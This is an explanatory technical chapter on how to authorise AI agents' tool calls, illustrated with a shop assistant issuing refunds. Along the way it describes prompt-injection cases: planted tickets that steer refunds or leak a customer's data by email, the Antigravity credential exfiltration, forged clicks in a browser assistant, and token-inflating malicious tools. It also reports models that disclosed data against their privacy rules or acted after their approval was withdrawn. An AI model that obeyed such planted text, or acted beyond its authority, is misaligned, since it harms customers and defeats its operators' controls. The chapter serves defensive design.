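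The narrowest option is *a credential for one task*. The shop's code could issue a token that allows one refund of up to 40 euros on order A-17 within the next five minutes. Surapani and colleagues call this just-in-time provisioning. The program needs some credential to request the token, so they recommend separating its identity from its authority to act. Its identity only establishes which program is running, and it receives authority after a check on the user, the policy and the proposed call. The shop still has to check who owns the order when it issues the token. Otherwise, the model could name B-52 and get a token for that order.

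| Credential behind the call | B-52 refund when Ana is signed in | B-52 refund when a support worker is signed in |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's service account | paid | paid |
| The signed-in user's own | refused | paid |
| One task: A-17, up to 40 euros, once | refused | refused |

In their survey *SoK*, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) support narrower, shorter-lived permissions. They argue that permissions fixed at sign-in suit programs that behave predictably, but an agent keeps its permissions even after hostile text has misled it. They also prove that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break a given set of permissions, because such a program could also solve the halting problem (determining whether any given program eventually stops), which is known to be impossible. They conclude that fixed permissions cannot govern agents, but the proof only rules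 out certifying every agent in advance. The shop can still find out that B-52 isn't Ana's order without predicting what the model will do.

### Checking the order itself

The shop can build a *record-level check*, which establishes whether this user may use this particular record, into the database query that finds the order:

```python
order = db.fetch_one(
    "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ? AND customer_id = ?",
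    [args["order_id"], session.user.id])
if order is None:
    raise PermissionError("order not found")
```

The query returns an order only if it belongs to the signed-in customer. Ana gets the same error for B-52 as for an order that doesn't exist, so the assistant can't reveal which order numbers are in use. Tools that only read data need the check too, because without it `get_order("B-52")` could disclose another customer's address.

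In 2025, the project-management company Asana had a failure of this kind in a server that let AI applications reach its customers' data through MCP. Asana found a bug on 4 June and took the server offline, according to UpGuard (2025), which quotes the company's disclosure. Users could potentially see other organisations' information, though only the kinds that their own permissions covered. SANS's *NewsBites* attributes this to "incomplete access control enforcement". The server apparently didn't reliably restrict users to their own organisation's records. Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), and no outside attack was involved.

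The shop can sometimes avoid the problem by having its code supply the order number. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide recommends this to reduce the model's work. Neither a planted ticket nor a request from Ana can then put B-52 into the call.

The order number has to come from a reliable source. If Ana opens the chat from the page for order A-17, the shop's code receives the number from her browser and still has to check that the order is hers, since people can alter what their browsers send. If she only describes the order, the code could give the model a numbered list of her orders and accept only a position on that list. The model might still choose the wrong order, but only from among Ana's. These positions work somewhat like Hardy's capabilities, because none of a customer's positions leads to another customer's order. A support worker's assistant has to search all orders, so each refund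 would still need a separate check.

### A decision about each call

Per-call authorisation can be written as a function:

decision = *f*(user, tool, arguments, context, policy)

Only the tool and arguments should come from the model. The context is the other records in the shop's systems, such as earlier refunds and open complaints, and the policy is the set of rules. The function should always return the same decision for the same inputs, so no model should help evaluate it.

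*Before the Tool Call* adds that an application should refuse the call if the policy is unavailable, and keep a signed record of every decision. Its sample refund policy compares the amount with a limit and checks the currency and the reason code, but it has no rule about who owns the order. If the limit were 1,000 euros, the policy would allow the refund on B-52.

In a public test with a $5,000 bounty, participants who tried to talk the model into misbehaving succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy. Under a restrictive policy, a similar group failed in all 879 attempts. The company that ran the test sells this kind of check, but the result is also evidence against installing one with loose rules, because the software checked calls under both policies.

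Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate divides the decision into five stages. Suppose the shop's policy covers `issue_refund`, allows refunds of up to 1,000 euros and requires an idempotency key. The code also takes Ana's order numbers from the database when she signs in, and her only order is A-17:

| Stage | `("B-52", 900)` | `("A-17", 900)` | `("A-17", 40)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: does the policy list this tool? | yes | yes | yes |
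| Authorisation: is the order on the allowed list? | no | yes | yes |
| Money: is the amount between 0 and 1,000? | – | yes | yes |
| Idempotency: did the shop's code supply a key? | – | yes | yes |
| Default deny: did every check pass? | refused | allowed | allowed |

ScopeGate stops the refund on B-52 at the authorisation stage. It also refuses a call if any check produces an error. The call in the middle column would pay Ana 900 euros for a 40-euro order. The published algorithm can't compare the amount with that order's price, because it has one ceiling per tool and checks each argument separately. The shop could set the ceiling at 40 euros for Ana's conversation, but a customer with a cheap order and an expensive one could still claim the higher amount on the cheaper order. The refund tool therefore needs its own check on the order's price. The idempotency stage checks only that a key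 is present, so the payment company still has to recognise a repeated key.

Mellafe Zuvic first tested ScopeGate with 48 fixed attempts to get around it, such as misspelled tool names, invisible characters in an account number and unusual amounts. ScopeGate blocked all of them. An earlier version had accepted an amount of NaN ("not a number"), a value computers use for undefined results. Checking whether NaN is above a ceiling always returns false, so the amount passed. The current version requires a finite number within the range.

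Next, a GLM-5.2 model tried to get past ScopeGate over 40 rounds, receiving the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorised attempts, all of which failed. Nine other attempts were malformed, and two were legitimate calls that ScopeGate allowed. These results are encouraging, but they don't provide a failure rate for future attacks, because a check without randomness always gives the same answer to the same input. An attacker who finds one input like NaN can keep using it until somebody fixes the code.

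ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test, but ten calls are too few to establish that it rarely blocks real work. If it wrongly refused one legitimate call in 20, it would still have about a 60% chance of allowing all ten (0.95¹⁰). At the 95% confidence level, the result is consistent with a wrongful refusal rate of up to about 26%.

### Rules written by a model

Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly, because text that changes the call could also change the policy. Suppose the shop asked a model to read the conversation and list the orders under discussion, then allowed refunds on those orders. The planted ticket could put B-52 on the list, and ScopeGate would approve the refund. Mellafe Zuvic also wants the policy to stay fixed throughout a conversation.

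Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a model write the rules for an agent's tool calls. Before the agent starts work, a model reads the user's request and writes a policy listing the permitted tools and argument values. Ordinary software then blocks every call that no rule allows. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the policy. It first decides, without seeing the latest tool result, whether a change may be needed, and reads the result only if so.

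Write *A*(*P*) for the set of calls that a policy *P* allows. A proposed policy *P*′ takes effect automatically if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that it allows nothing new. A solver, a program for checking logical formulas, determines whether this holds. If *P*′ would allow any additional call, the change needs approval. The developer can send these requests to a person, refuse them all or approve them all.

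On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 2.5% with only the initial policy, and to 1.0% with updates. It fell to zero when a person reviewed the policies. Shi and colleagues obtained the 1.0% figure by approving every expansion of permissions automatically, as a worst case, so it measures how well the model writes rules, with no contribution from the limit on new permissions. Only 6% of proposed updates were expansions, so asking a person about each one might be practical.

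*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent still depends on a model to filter out malicious instructions. This is true when expansions are approved automatically. Even without automatic approval, a policy that starts out too broad leaves a gap. If Ana asks for a refund on her latest order without giving its number, the initial policy may have to allow any order number. After reading the planted ticket, the model could narrow the policy to B-52, and the change would take effect without approval because it adds no permissions.

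In AgentCap (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), a developer writes the rules, and the system issues a signed token for each approved call. In the sample banking policy, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The agent must already have permission to check the balance, and the recipient must appear in a source that the developer trusts, such as the user's request. If the recipient appears only in untrusted text, the system refuses the call. AgentCap reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4 and from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o. Each figure comes from one run, and none of the attackers adapted to the defence.

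Both systems treat the user's request as a source of authority, which causes a problem for the shop:

| Source of the number B-52 | ScopeGate, limited to Ana's orders | Progent | AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted ticket | refuses | refuses if the policy names A-17 and nobody approves a change | refuses if the developer marked ticket text as untrusted |
| A request from Ana | refuses | probably allows | accepts the order number |

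Progent explicitly assumes an honest user. That makes sense for a personal assistant whose owner may use everything the assistant can reach, but Ana has no right to most of the shop's orders. With either system, the shop would need to add its own rule about who owns an order. In Progent, it could forbid refunds on other customers' orders through a general rule, which the model's rules cannot override.

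### When the facts change before the call runs

Suppose a support worker approves Ana's refund at noon and the assistant prepares the call. At 12:01 a colleague sends Ana a replacement and withdraws the approval. If the application relies on its noon check, it will still issue the refund at 12:02. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembering the results of earlier checks applies here.

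*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, July 2026) proposes *commit-time authorisation*, which requires at least one complete and current justification to cover the exact change being made at the moment it takes effect. For example, an approval to update ticket 42 can't justify a change to ticket 99, even if the approval is still valid and neither ticket has changed.

A system that checks each fact about an approval separately can make a change that no approval covers. Suppose someone gives approval 3 for version 7 of a ticket. The ticket moves on to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but then withdraws it. A check for any valid approval will find approval 3, and a check for an approval that matches the current version will find approval 4. If the system combines the two results, it will change the ticket without a valid approval for version 8. Santos-Grueiro's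 design therefore requires all the evidence to belong to the same approval.

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 flaws that had been published and fixed in three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running a command with different arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 came from one product, so the collection doesn't indicate how common these flaws are.

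Models often fail to notice when an approval or another required condition changes partway through a task. In one experiment with 36 such runs per model, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30 when neither was told of the change. When the software notified them, the counts fell to one and zero. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, improved only from 26 to 15, mostly because it had already sent the final request before a notice could arrive.

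Telling the model about a change also doesn't help if the change comes after the model's last turn. In a test with LangChain's approval feature, the facts changed while the call was waiting for approval, and LangChain made all 28 requested changes without valid authority. In matched tests, Santos-Grueiro's check blocked all 28.

Repeating the check just before the change still leaves a short gap. When one service held the approvals and another held the tickets, a final recheck stopped every change whose approval had already gone. But it failed in all 15 runs in which the approval disappeared after the recheck. To close the gap, the check and the change have to be a single indivisible operation. In the shop, one database command could do both:

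```sql
UPDATE orders
SET refunded = refunded + :amount
WHERE id = :order_id AND customer_id = :signed_in_customer
  AND claim_status = 'approved'
  AND refunded + :amount <= paid
```

The command changes nothing and the shop sends no payment if the order isn't Ana's, the approval no longer exists, or the refund exceeds what she paid. The command also prevents two simultaneous refunds from both using the same 40 euros.

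The payment company has its own database, so this command cannot include the payment. For separate services, Santos-Grueiro uses a reservation, a single-use permission that allows one exact change and expires after a set time. The receiving service uses up the reservation in the same operation that makes the change. But a reservation can remain usable until it expires even if someone withdraws the original approval, so the shop would want it to last only seconds.

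Santos-Grueiro's system added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds, compared with a simpler check that used the same reservations. When 16 programs tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its change made the others' approvals out of date. That would be a problem for a busy shared document, but the shop rarely needs to issue 16 refunds on one order at once.

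### The cost of writing rules

Somebody has to write these rules, and a bad rule can turn away customers with valid claims. The AgentCap tests provide some evidence of this. With no attack under way, AgentCap lowered the AgentDojo task completion rate by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent with GPT-4o. It matched AgentCap's attack success rate but completed 68.04% of tasks, compared with AgentCap's 78.35%. Progent's model had often limited arguments to values it predicted, which blocked legitimate calls with other values.

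The comparison favours handwritten rules, but the researchers had the benchmark's task descriptions when they wrote AgentCap's rules, whereas a shop can't read its customers' requests in advance. Even with the descriptions, they wrote two conflicting rules in their customer-service policy that made the `delete_customer` tool impossible to use, as their checking software found. Some of the attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o did so because the policy left an argument unprotected or didn't mark a field as untrusted.

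One wrongful refusal can also lead to others. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 by default and drops to 0.56 after one refused call. The sample banking policy requires 0.8 to send money. By the published formula, the agent would need 79 normal results to get back to 0.8. Strict rules caused a similar problem in Santos-Grueiro's tests. The approval applied to a whole version of a ticket, so even a change to a field the model had never read invalidated the approval.

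A refusal doesn't always end the task. When Progent blocks a call, it returns the reason to the model, which can try a permitted alternative. The checks are also fast. Each step in AgentCap takes less than 0.2 milliseconds, and the system in *Before the Tool Call* takes a median of 53 milliseconds. The main burden is the time people spend writing and maintaining the rules.

How much time this takes depends on what the assistant does. A personal assistant may receive almost any request, so its developer can't write a rule for each one. Rules written by a model are a reasonable extra layer in that case, as long as fixed rules still protect the most sensitive tools. The shop's case is easier because its website probably already stops customers from opening each other's orders, and the refund tool can use the same rule. The shop can also test a new rule on last year's refunds before turning it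 on, which would give it many more legitimate calls to learn from than the ten in ScopeGate's test.

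## Permitted calls that add up to harm

Suppose the shop now checks ownership in every tool that touches an order. Ana asks for help with a damaged lamp from order A-17. The assistant calls `get_order("A-17")`, and the check passes because the order is hers. It searches old tickets for similar complaints, and one result contains text planted by another customer. The assistant then calls `send_email` to send Ana's name, home address and purchases to a stranger. The shop lets its assistant send email because support often involves writing to couriers and repair firms. Its rules allow each of these calls, but together they disclose Ana's personal details.

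If the assistant only wrote to the signed-in customer, the shop could prevent this by fixing the recipient in code. But when the assistant may write to other people, the harm depends on where the email's contents came from, and a check on a single call examines only a string, which doesn't show its source. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the same weakness in sandboxes that permit outgoing email, where planted text can still get sensitive data out in a plausible message.

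### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining access to private data, exposure to content an attacker controls, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The shop's assistant has all three through `get_order`, `search_tickets` and `send_email`. Removing any one would close this route, but developers can easily overlook an outgoing channel. Even a tool that only opens web pages can send data out in the address it requests.

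Meta turned a similar list into a design rule, the Agents Rule of Two, which Willison (2025) discussed that November in *Prompt injection*. The rule allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision.

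The shop could follow this rule by searching tickets in one session, and reading orders and sending email in another. But if the ticket session passes a written summary to the other one, the untrusted text comes with it. Even under this rule, an assistant that reads strangers' text and sends email, but has no private data, could send a customer a false message.

Google's Antigravity, a programming environment with an AI agent, met all three of Willison's conditions. The security company PromptArmor showed that a web page posing as an integration guide could lead the Gemini model to collect login credentials and code from a user's workspace. Willison reports that the agent then sent them out by having a browser agent visit a malicious site. Programmers routinely want an agent to read guides, open project files and visit websites, so a fix has to restrict how these actions are combined. For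 example, the software could stop the browser agent from opening unfamiliar sites once the session has read a credential.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant runs one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but Manifold found that it never checked whether the click was real. Another browser extension could forge a click and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical if the user had let Claude act without asking. The tasks were legitimate, but the assistant had no reliable record of who had requested them. Browsers mark clicks that scripts generate, so the missing check is simple.

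### Asking the model to keep data private

The shop could tell the model not to share personal details. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested such instructions on five DeepSeek and Claude models in August 2026. Each model received an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and had to prepare a product offer as a tool call. In most sessions, a planted memo claimed that the offer required some or all of these details. The memo had five versions of increasing strength, the strongest being a purported override from a compliance manager.

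The researchers combined each level of pressure with four versions of the privacy rule:

| Privacy rule in the prompt | Sessions with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 |
| Use as little personal data as possible | 18 of 30 |
| Do not send these four details | 14 of 30 |
| The same ban, for this purpose and destination, taking precedence over any memo | 8 of 30 |

In 40 of 90 sessions, models broke a rule they had been given. Under the strictest rule, the two DeepSeek models disclosed nothing, but the three Claude models disclosed information in 8 of 18 sessions. The test measured only the calls that models proposed, because the software captured them without sending anything.

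Each combination of model, memo and rule ran only once, which is too few runs to rank the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, with disclosures in 5 of its 24 sessions, but in 10 of the other 19 the software could not extract any arguments to examine. The test did not include any Claude 5 models, which may do better.

Watching the model's replies would not have been enough either, because the DeepSeek models disclosed data in 26 sessions and never described this as an exception to the rule. Dong and colleagues recommend that software check each argument's source, purpose and destination before the call runs.

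### Labels that travel with the data

*Data-flow tracking*, also known as information-flow control, makes such a check possible by attaching a label to every value. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft use two-part labels that record whether a value comes from a trusted source and who may read it.

Write a label as (*s*, *R*), where *s* is the source and *R* the set of permitted readers. When software combines two values, the result gets the label

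(*s*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*s*₂, *R*₂) = (*s*, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

where *s* is "trusted" only if both sources are trusted. Only people who may read both values may read the result. If *C* is the set of people who will receive a message, the application may send it only if *C* ⊆ *R*, meaning that every recipient is a permitted reader.

In the shop, the labels might look like this:

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
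|---|---|---|
| Details of order A-17 | trusted | Ana, shop staff |
| Staff note about possible fraud | trusted | shop staff |
| Ticket from the customer behind B-52 | untrusted | that customer, shop staff |
| Order details plus staff note | trusted | shop staff |
| Order details plus ticket | untrusted | shop staff |

For the email to the stranger, *C* contains only the stranger, who is not a permitted reader of Ana's order, so the application refuses the call. It would send the same details to Ana, but it would refuse to send her the combined text if the model added the staff note.

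Costa and colleagues also use a source rule, which allows a call with consequences only if the choice of tool and the arguments come from trusted sources. The stranger's address came from a ticket, so this rule blocks the email too. *SPA* (2026), a related design, rejects a call if even one argument isn't trusted enough. The shop needs both rules because the reader rule, which limits what an attacker can learn, would not stop a planted refund, and the source rule would not stop the model from sending Ana's details to the wrong person by mistake.

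Labelling what a model writes is difficult because any text in the conversation may have influenced it. The safe choice is to give the output the combined label of the whole conversation. Once the assistant has read another customer's ticket, everything it writes is labelled untrusted and readable only by staff, so it can't email Ana about her own lamp. Several systems avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the calls.

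### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the data

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it as an exception to years of "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution to prompt injection. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works and proposes an extension.

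Suppose Ana asks the assistant to find the repair firm that helped other customers with broken lamps, and to email it the details of order A-17. A *privileged model* reads her request but none of the tickets. It writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python:

```python
order = get_order("A-17")
tickets = search_tickets("broken lamp")
address = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the repair firm's email address", tickets)
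send_email(to=address, body=order)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it reaches the third statement, it passes the tickets to a *quarantined model*, which has no tools and can only return a value. Planted text may lead this model to return a stranger's address. But the text can't add a refund or any other call, because the privileged model finished the program before any model read the tickets.

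The interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. `address` inherits the labels of the tickets, so an attacker can't make text trusted by passing it through the quarantined model. Before each call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that checks the tool, the arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. The policy denies the `send_email` call because the address is untrusted and only Ana and the staff may read the body. CaMeL can also ask the user for confirmation, as TechSpot explains.

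The policy would also deny an email to the real repair firm, because that address comes from the tickets too. The shop could solve this by keeping its own list of approved firms and having the plan take the address from that list. The shop would also need to add the chosen firm to the permitted readers of Ana's order.

Published results for CaMeL on AgentDojo are consistent on security but differ on how much it reduces task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it eliminates nearly all the attacks while keeping task performance comparable, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls its effect on task completion comparatively modest. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) reports a much larger effect. With the Qwen3-max model, no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 43.1% of tasks without an attacker present, compared with 66.3% for an undefended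 agent. On a subset of 200 test cases, CaMeL took an average of 81.7 seconds instead of 6.31 because it repeatedly called the model to write code.

Li and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system, and their results depend on how well Qwen3-max writes plans. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that CaMeL will prevent fewer tasks from being completed as models get better at planning and writing code. A developer considering CaMeL should therefore test it with the model the application will use.

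*Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that features of CaMeL's restricted Python, such as exceptions, make it hard to prove where information can flow, and recommends a language designed for security.

CaMeL also judges each call separately as it comes up. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that its policies can't naturally express a requirement such as "every ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed". Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before the first call. It converts the program into a set of states and possible steps between them, and a program called a model checker searches every path for a violation. For example, the shop could require

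**A**[¬issue_refund **U** approve_claim]

which means that on every path (**A**), the plan issues no refund until (**U**) it has approved the claim. If some path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the privileged model, which can repair the plan. No tool has run at that point, so there is nothing to undo. CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans, because it assumes that a loop can run any number of times. Rules about actual values, such as the size of a refund, still have to wait until the call.

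### FIDES and ToolFence

A plan written in advance works well when its steps don't depend on what the data contain. The privileged model can include branches for possibilities it foresees, but it can't easily plan for a request such as "read this email and do what it asks". Costa and colleagues estimate that the data determine the steps in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, and about 43% of its tasks involving banking or the chat program Slack.

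Their own system, FIDES, lets the model choose one call at a time, as in an ordinary agent. If a tool result would make the conversation's label stricter, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can then pass the variable to another tool, have a quarantined model extract something from it, or open it and accept the stricter label.

FIDES can account for how much information an answer can carry. A yes-or-no answer from a quarantined model has little room for hostile instructions, so a policy may let it influence a decision even if the policy bars free text from doing so. The FIDES tests did not include this feature.

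With no checks, 152 planted attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o. When the software enforced policies based on labels, none did, with or without FIDES. These counts leave out attacks that only changed the wording of an answer. Costa and colleagues also measured how many tasks the agents completed without an attacker:

| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
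|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The ordinary agent completes fewer tasks under the checks, and FIDES recovers part of that loss except on the travel tasks, where the policies let many tools run after the agent has read untrusted text and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. The paper gives no running times, but notes that queries to the quarantined model add delay.

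FIDES restricts only direct flows of data. If the shop's assistant emails a repair firm only when an order contains a lamp, the firm can learn that an order contains a lamp just from receiving an email. Preventing this would mean blocking almost all outgoing calls once the agent has read private data.

ToolFence, by Li and colleagues, has a model write the rules from the user's request, as Progent does. Each permission covers a particular tool, usually limits the number of uses, and states where each sensitive argument must come from. The argument may have to match a value in the request exactly or appear in the output of a named tool. In the shop, a permission could require the repair firm's address to come from the list of approved firms, so an address from a ticket would fail the check.

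Ordinary software compares each call with these permissions. If a needed permission is missing, a separate model decides whether the user's request justifies adding it. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero, while task completion without attacks fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. The agent with ToolFence took 10.3 seconds on average on the same subset of 200 test cases, 1.63 times as long as the undefended agent.

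ToolFence was less effective on AgentLAB, a benchmark whose attacks spread instructions across several records so that the harmful step appears only after several legitimate ones. It lowered the attack success rate from 76.3% to 29.4%, while the rate with CaMeL was 35.2%. Li and colleagues say such attacks can make a harmful call look like a necessary part of the task, and the reviewing model may then grant a permission that is too broad.

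Checking where a value came from also fails when the user supplies the attacker's value. In a separate test of ToolFence's permissions, five unauthorised calls passed every check. All five came from one banking task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord".

### Over-blocking and the choice of labels

Labels become stricter as values mix and never relax on their own, so in a long task more and more calls carry strict labels. Researchers call this *label creep*. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents that shared a task, without a language model, and measured the share of tool calls that introduced or carried a high-sensitivity label.

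The share fell when only particular agents had the sensitive tools, or when agents communicated directly instead of through a coordinator that accumulates every agent's labels. In tasks with 20 calls, four of them sensitive, the share was about five percentage points higher with a central coordinator than with direct links. Using more agents also lowered the share, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement prevented label creep completely.

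Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need *declassification*, a controlled way to relax a label. The shop could let Ana choose a repair firm on her account page, and the shop's code would then add that firm to the permitted readers of order A-17. The permission would come from her login session, so text in a ticket could not create it.

*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs contributed to a call and keeps only their labels. In a test with a rule against untrusted inputs, it blocked all 34 attack calls. But a wrong estimate can remove the label that would have stopped an attack, and a test this small can't rule out a failure rate of about 8%.

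The data also need initial labels. Costa and colleagues assume that these arrive with the data or that software can infer them. For an email, they treat the sender and recipients as the permitted readers, although someone may have shared it more widely. They suggest that a system could also mark a document as trusted if a classifier finds no attack in it, but warn that relying on such classifiers can weaken the guarantees.

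In their AgentDojo tests, they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This allows a fair comparison of agent designs, but the result of zero successful attacks depends on labels chosen with knowledge of the attacks. A shop's developers don't have a list of attacks to work from, so they should label each field from `get_order` separately, with the price and status as trusted and the customer's delivery note as untrusted.

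Labeling data with its permitted readers is easier when an application already stores the relevant facts. The shop's database records who placed each order, so that field can be used for both the ownership check and the list of readers. A company assistant that searches meeting notes and shared documents may have no reliable record of who should see what. Strict default labels would then block a lot of ordinary work, while loose ones would leak private data.

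### Limits on totals

Labels don't limit how often a call is made. Suppose a support worker's assistant may refund up to 50 euros at a time without further approval. After 200 refunds of 50 euros, the shop has paid out 10,000 euros, even if every refund was for a real order and a permitted amount. Surapani and colleagues call limits on such combined effects "aggregation bounds" and list them among the main unresolved gaps in authorising agents.

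A basic limit is a running total. If *a*₁ to *a*ₙ₋₁ are the refunds already authorised in some period and *B* is the budget, the application allows the next refund *a*ₙ only if

*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ ≤ *B*

As with refunds on a single order, the application must check and update the total in one indivisible operation.

The total should also cover more than one conversation, or an attacker could reset it by starting a new one. The shop could keep daily totals for each customer and each support worker. A planted ticket could still trigger a few small refunds in many conversations, so the shop also needs a combined limit for all its assistants.

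Calls that only read data need limits too. A support worker's assistant has good reason to open one customer's record, but if it opens 50,000, it has copied the customer database. ToolFence's budgets would not stop this, because they don't apply to read-only calls. The shop could limit how many customers' records an assistant opens in an hour.

The cost of running the model can also add up. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built malicious versions of ordinary tools that repeatedly delayed their real answer and prompted further calls with long arguments. Across six models tested in a simulator, the increase in output tokens per request ranged from about 66-fold to 658-fold. The largest increase was for Mistral Large, which went from an average of 87 tokens to 57,255. These ratios are so high partly because the original requests were very short, and they count only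 output tokens.

The models usually still completed the user's task, so checking the final answer would not reveal the attack. On one benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B made the extra calls and still answered correctly in 96.2% of cases, close to its normal success rate of 98.1%. The attack slowed other work on the same hardware to about half its usual speed. Safety models that reviewed the full sequence of calls flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks.

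A limit on each response doesn't prevent this, because the model can write up to the limit on every call. The simulator allowed 16,384 tokens per response, so six calls could produce 98,304. Zhou and colleagues found that limits on a whole session's tokens or tool calls did cap the cost, but the attacks often used up whatever the limits allowed. An application should therefore set its limits close to what each kind of task normally needs. If an order lookup usually takes 260 tokens, a limit of 2,000 would keep the increase below eightfold, though it would also cut off the occasional lookup that needs more.

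## Tools run by someone else

Until now the shop has written and run all its own tools. Suppose its courier offers a tool called `track_parcel`, which the assistant can use to tell customers where their parcels are. The courier writes the description that the shop's model will read, and the code runs on the courier's computers. The shop can't inspect that code, and the courier can change it or the description at any time.

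Many such tools use MCP, an open standard that lets applications discover and call tools on separate servers. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, a figure that Surapani and colleagues cite. Stein collected the tools from GitHub and from Smithery, a site that lists MCP servers. The count measures how many tools people have published, and many may have few users or none.

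Stein estimated use from download figures for 3,854 servers offering 42,498 tools. Tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance, grew from 27% to 65% of estimated use over the 16 months. Download figures don't measure whether anyone called the tools afterwards. A tool's publisher may be unaffiliated with the service the tool connects to. For example, an unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built calendar tools into their own products.

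### Host, client and server

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three kinds of program. The *host* is the application the user deals with, in this case the shop's assistant. A *server* offers tools, and may run on the same computer as the host or elsewhere on the internet. For each server, the host creates a *client*, which communicates only with that server. The host keeps the conversation, enforces security policies and handles the user's decisions about what to allow.

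The client requests the available tools with a message called `tools/list`. The courier's reply might include this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "track_parcel",
  "description": "Find out where a parcel is.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "parcel": { "type": "string", "description": "Tracking number" }
    },
    "required": ["parcel"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
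}
```

The host gives this definition to the model alongside the shop's own. If the model calls the tool, the client sends the courier's server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments, and the server runs the tool and returns a result. The call passes through the host before it reaches the courier, so the shop can refuse it.

Text from a server run by someone else can enter the model's prompt in several places. The server supplies the tool's name, its description and the description of each field. It can also supply `instructions`, which Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) describes as optional guidance for language models on using the server. After a call, the model also reads the tool's results and error messages.

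MCP is designed to keep servers from reading the whole conversation or seeing into other servers, so the courier receives a tracking number but doesn't learn what Ana complained about. This separation doesn't limit the courier's influence on the model, though, because its tool description is in the same prompt as the definition of `issue_refund` and can affect how the model uses that tool too.

Each server also supplies its own name, and the protocol doesn't verify it, so a host shouldn't base security decisions on that name. Two servers may offer tools with the same name, such as `search`, so the host has to tell them apart, for example by assigning each a different prefix.

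### What the specification requires

The newest version of the specification is dated 28 July 2026, and the Model Context Protocol roadmap schedules the next for 30 March 2027. It distinguishes what a program "must" do from what it "should" do, which is a recommendation. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) contains the main rules for calls:

| Subject | Servers | Clients and applications |
|---|---|---|
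| Arguments | must validate all of them | should show them to the user before the call |
| Access | must have proper access controls | – |
| Results | must sanitise them | should validate them before the model reads them |
| Frequency and time | must limit how often tools run | should set time limits |
| User confirmation | – | should ask before sensitive operations |
| Annotations | may provide them | must distrust them unless the server is trusted |

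Most of the strict rules apply to servers, but the shop can't verify that the courier follows them, and a hostile server won't follow them. The rules for the application are mostly recommendations. A host that runs every call without asking anyone goes against the recommendation that a person should always be able to refuse, but it breaks no strict rule.

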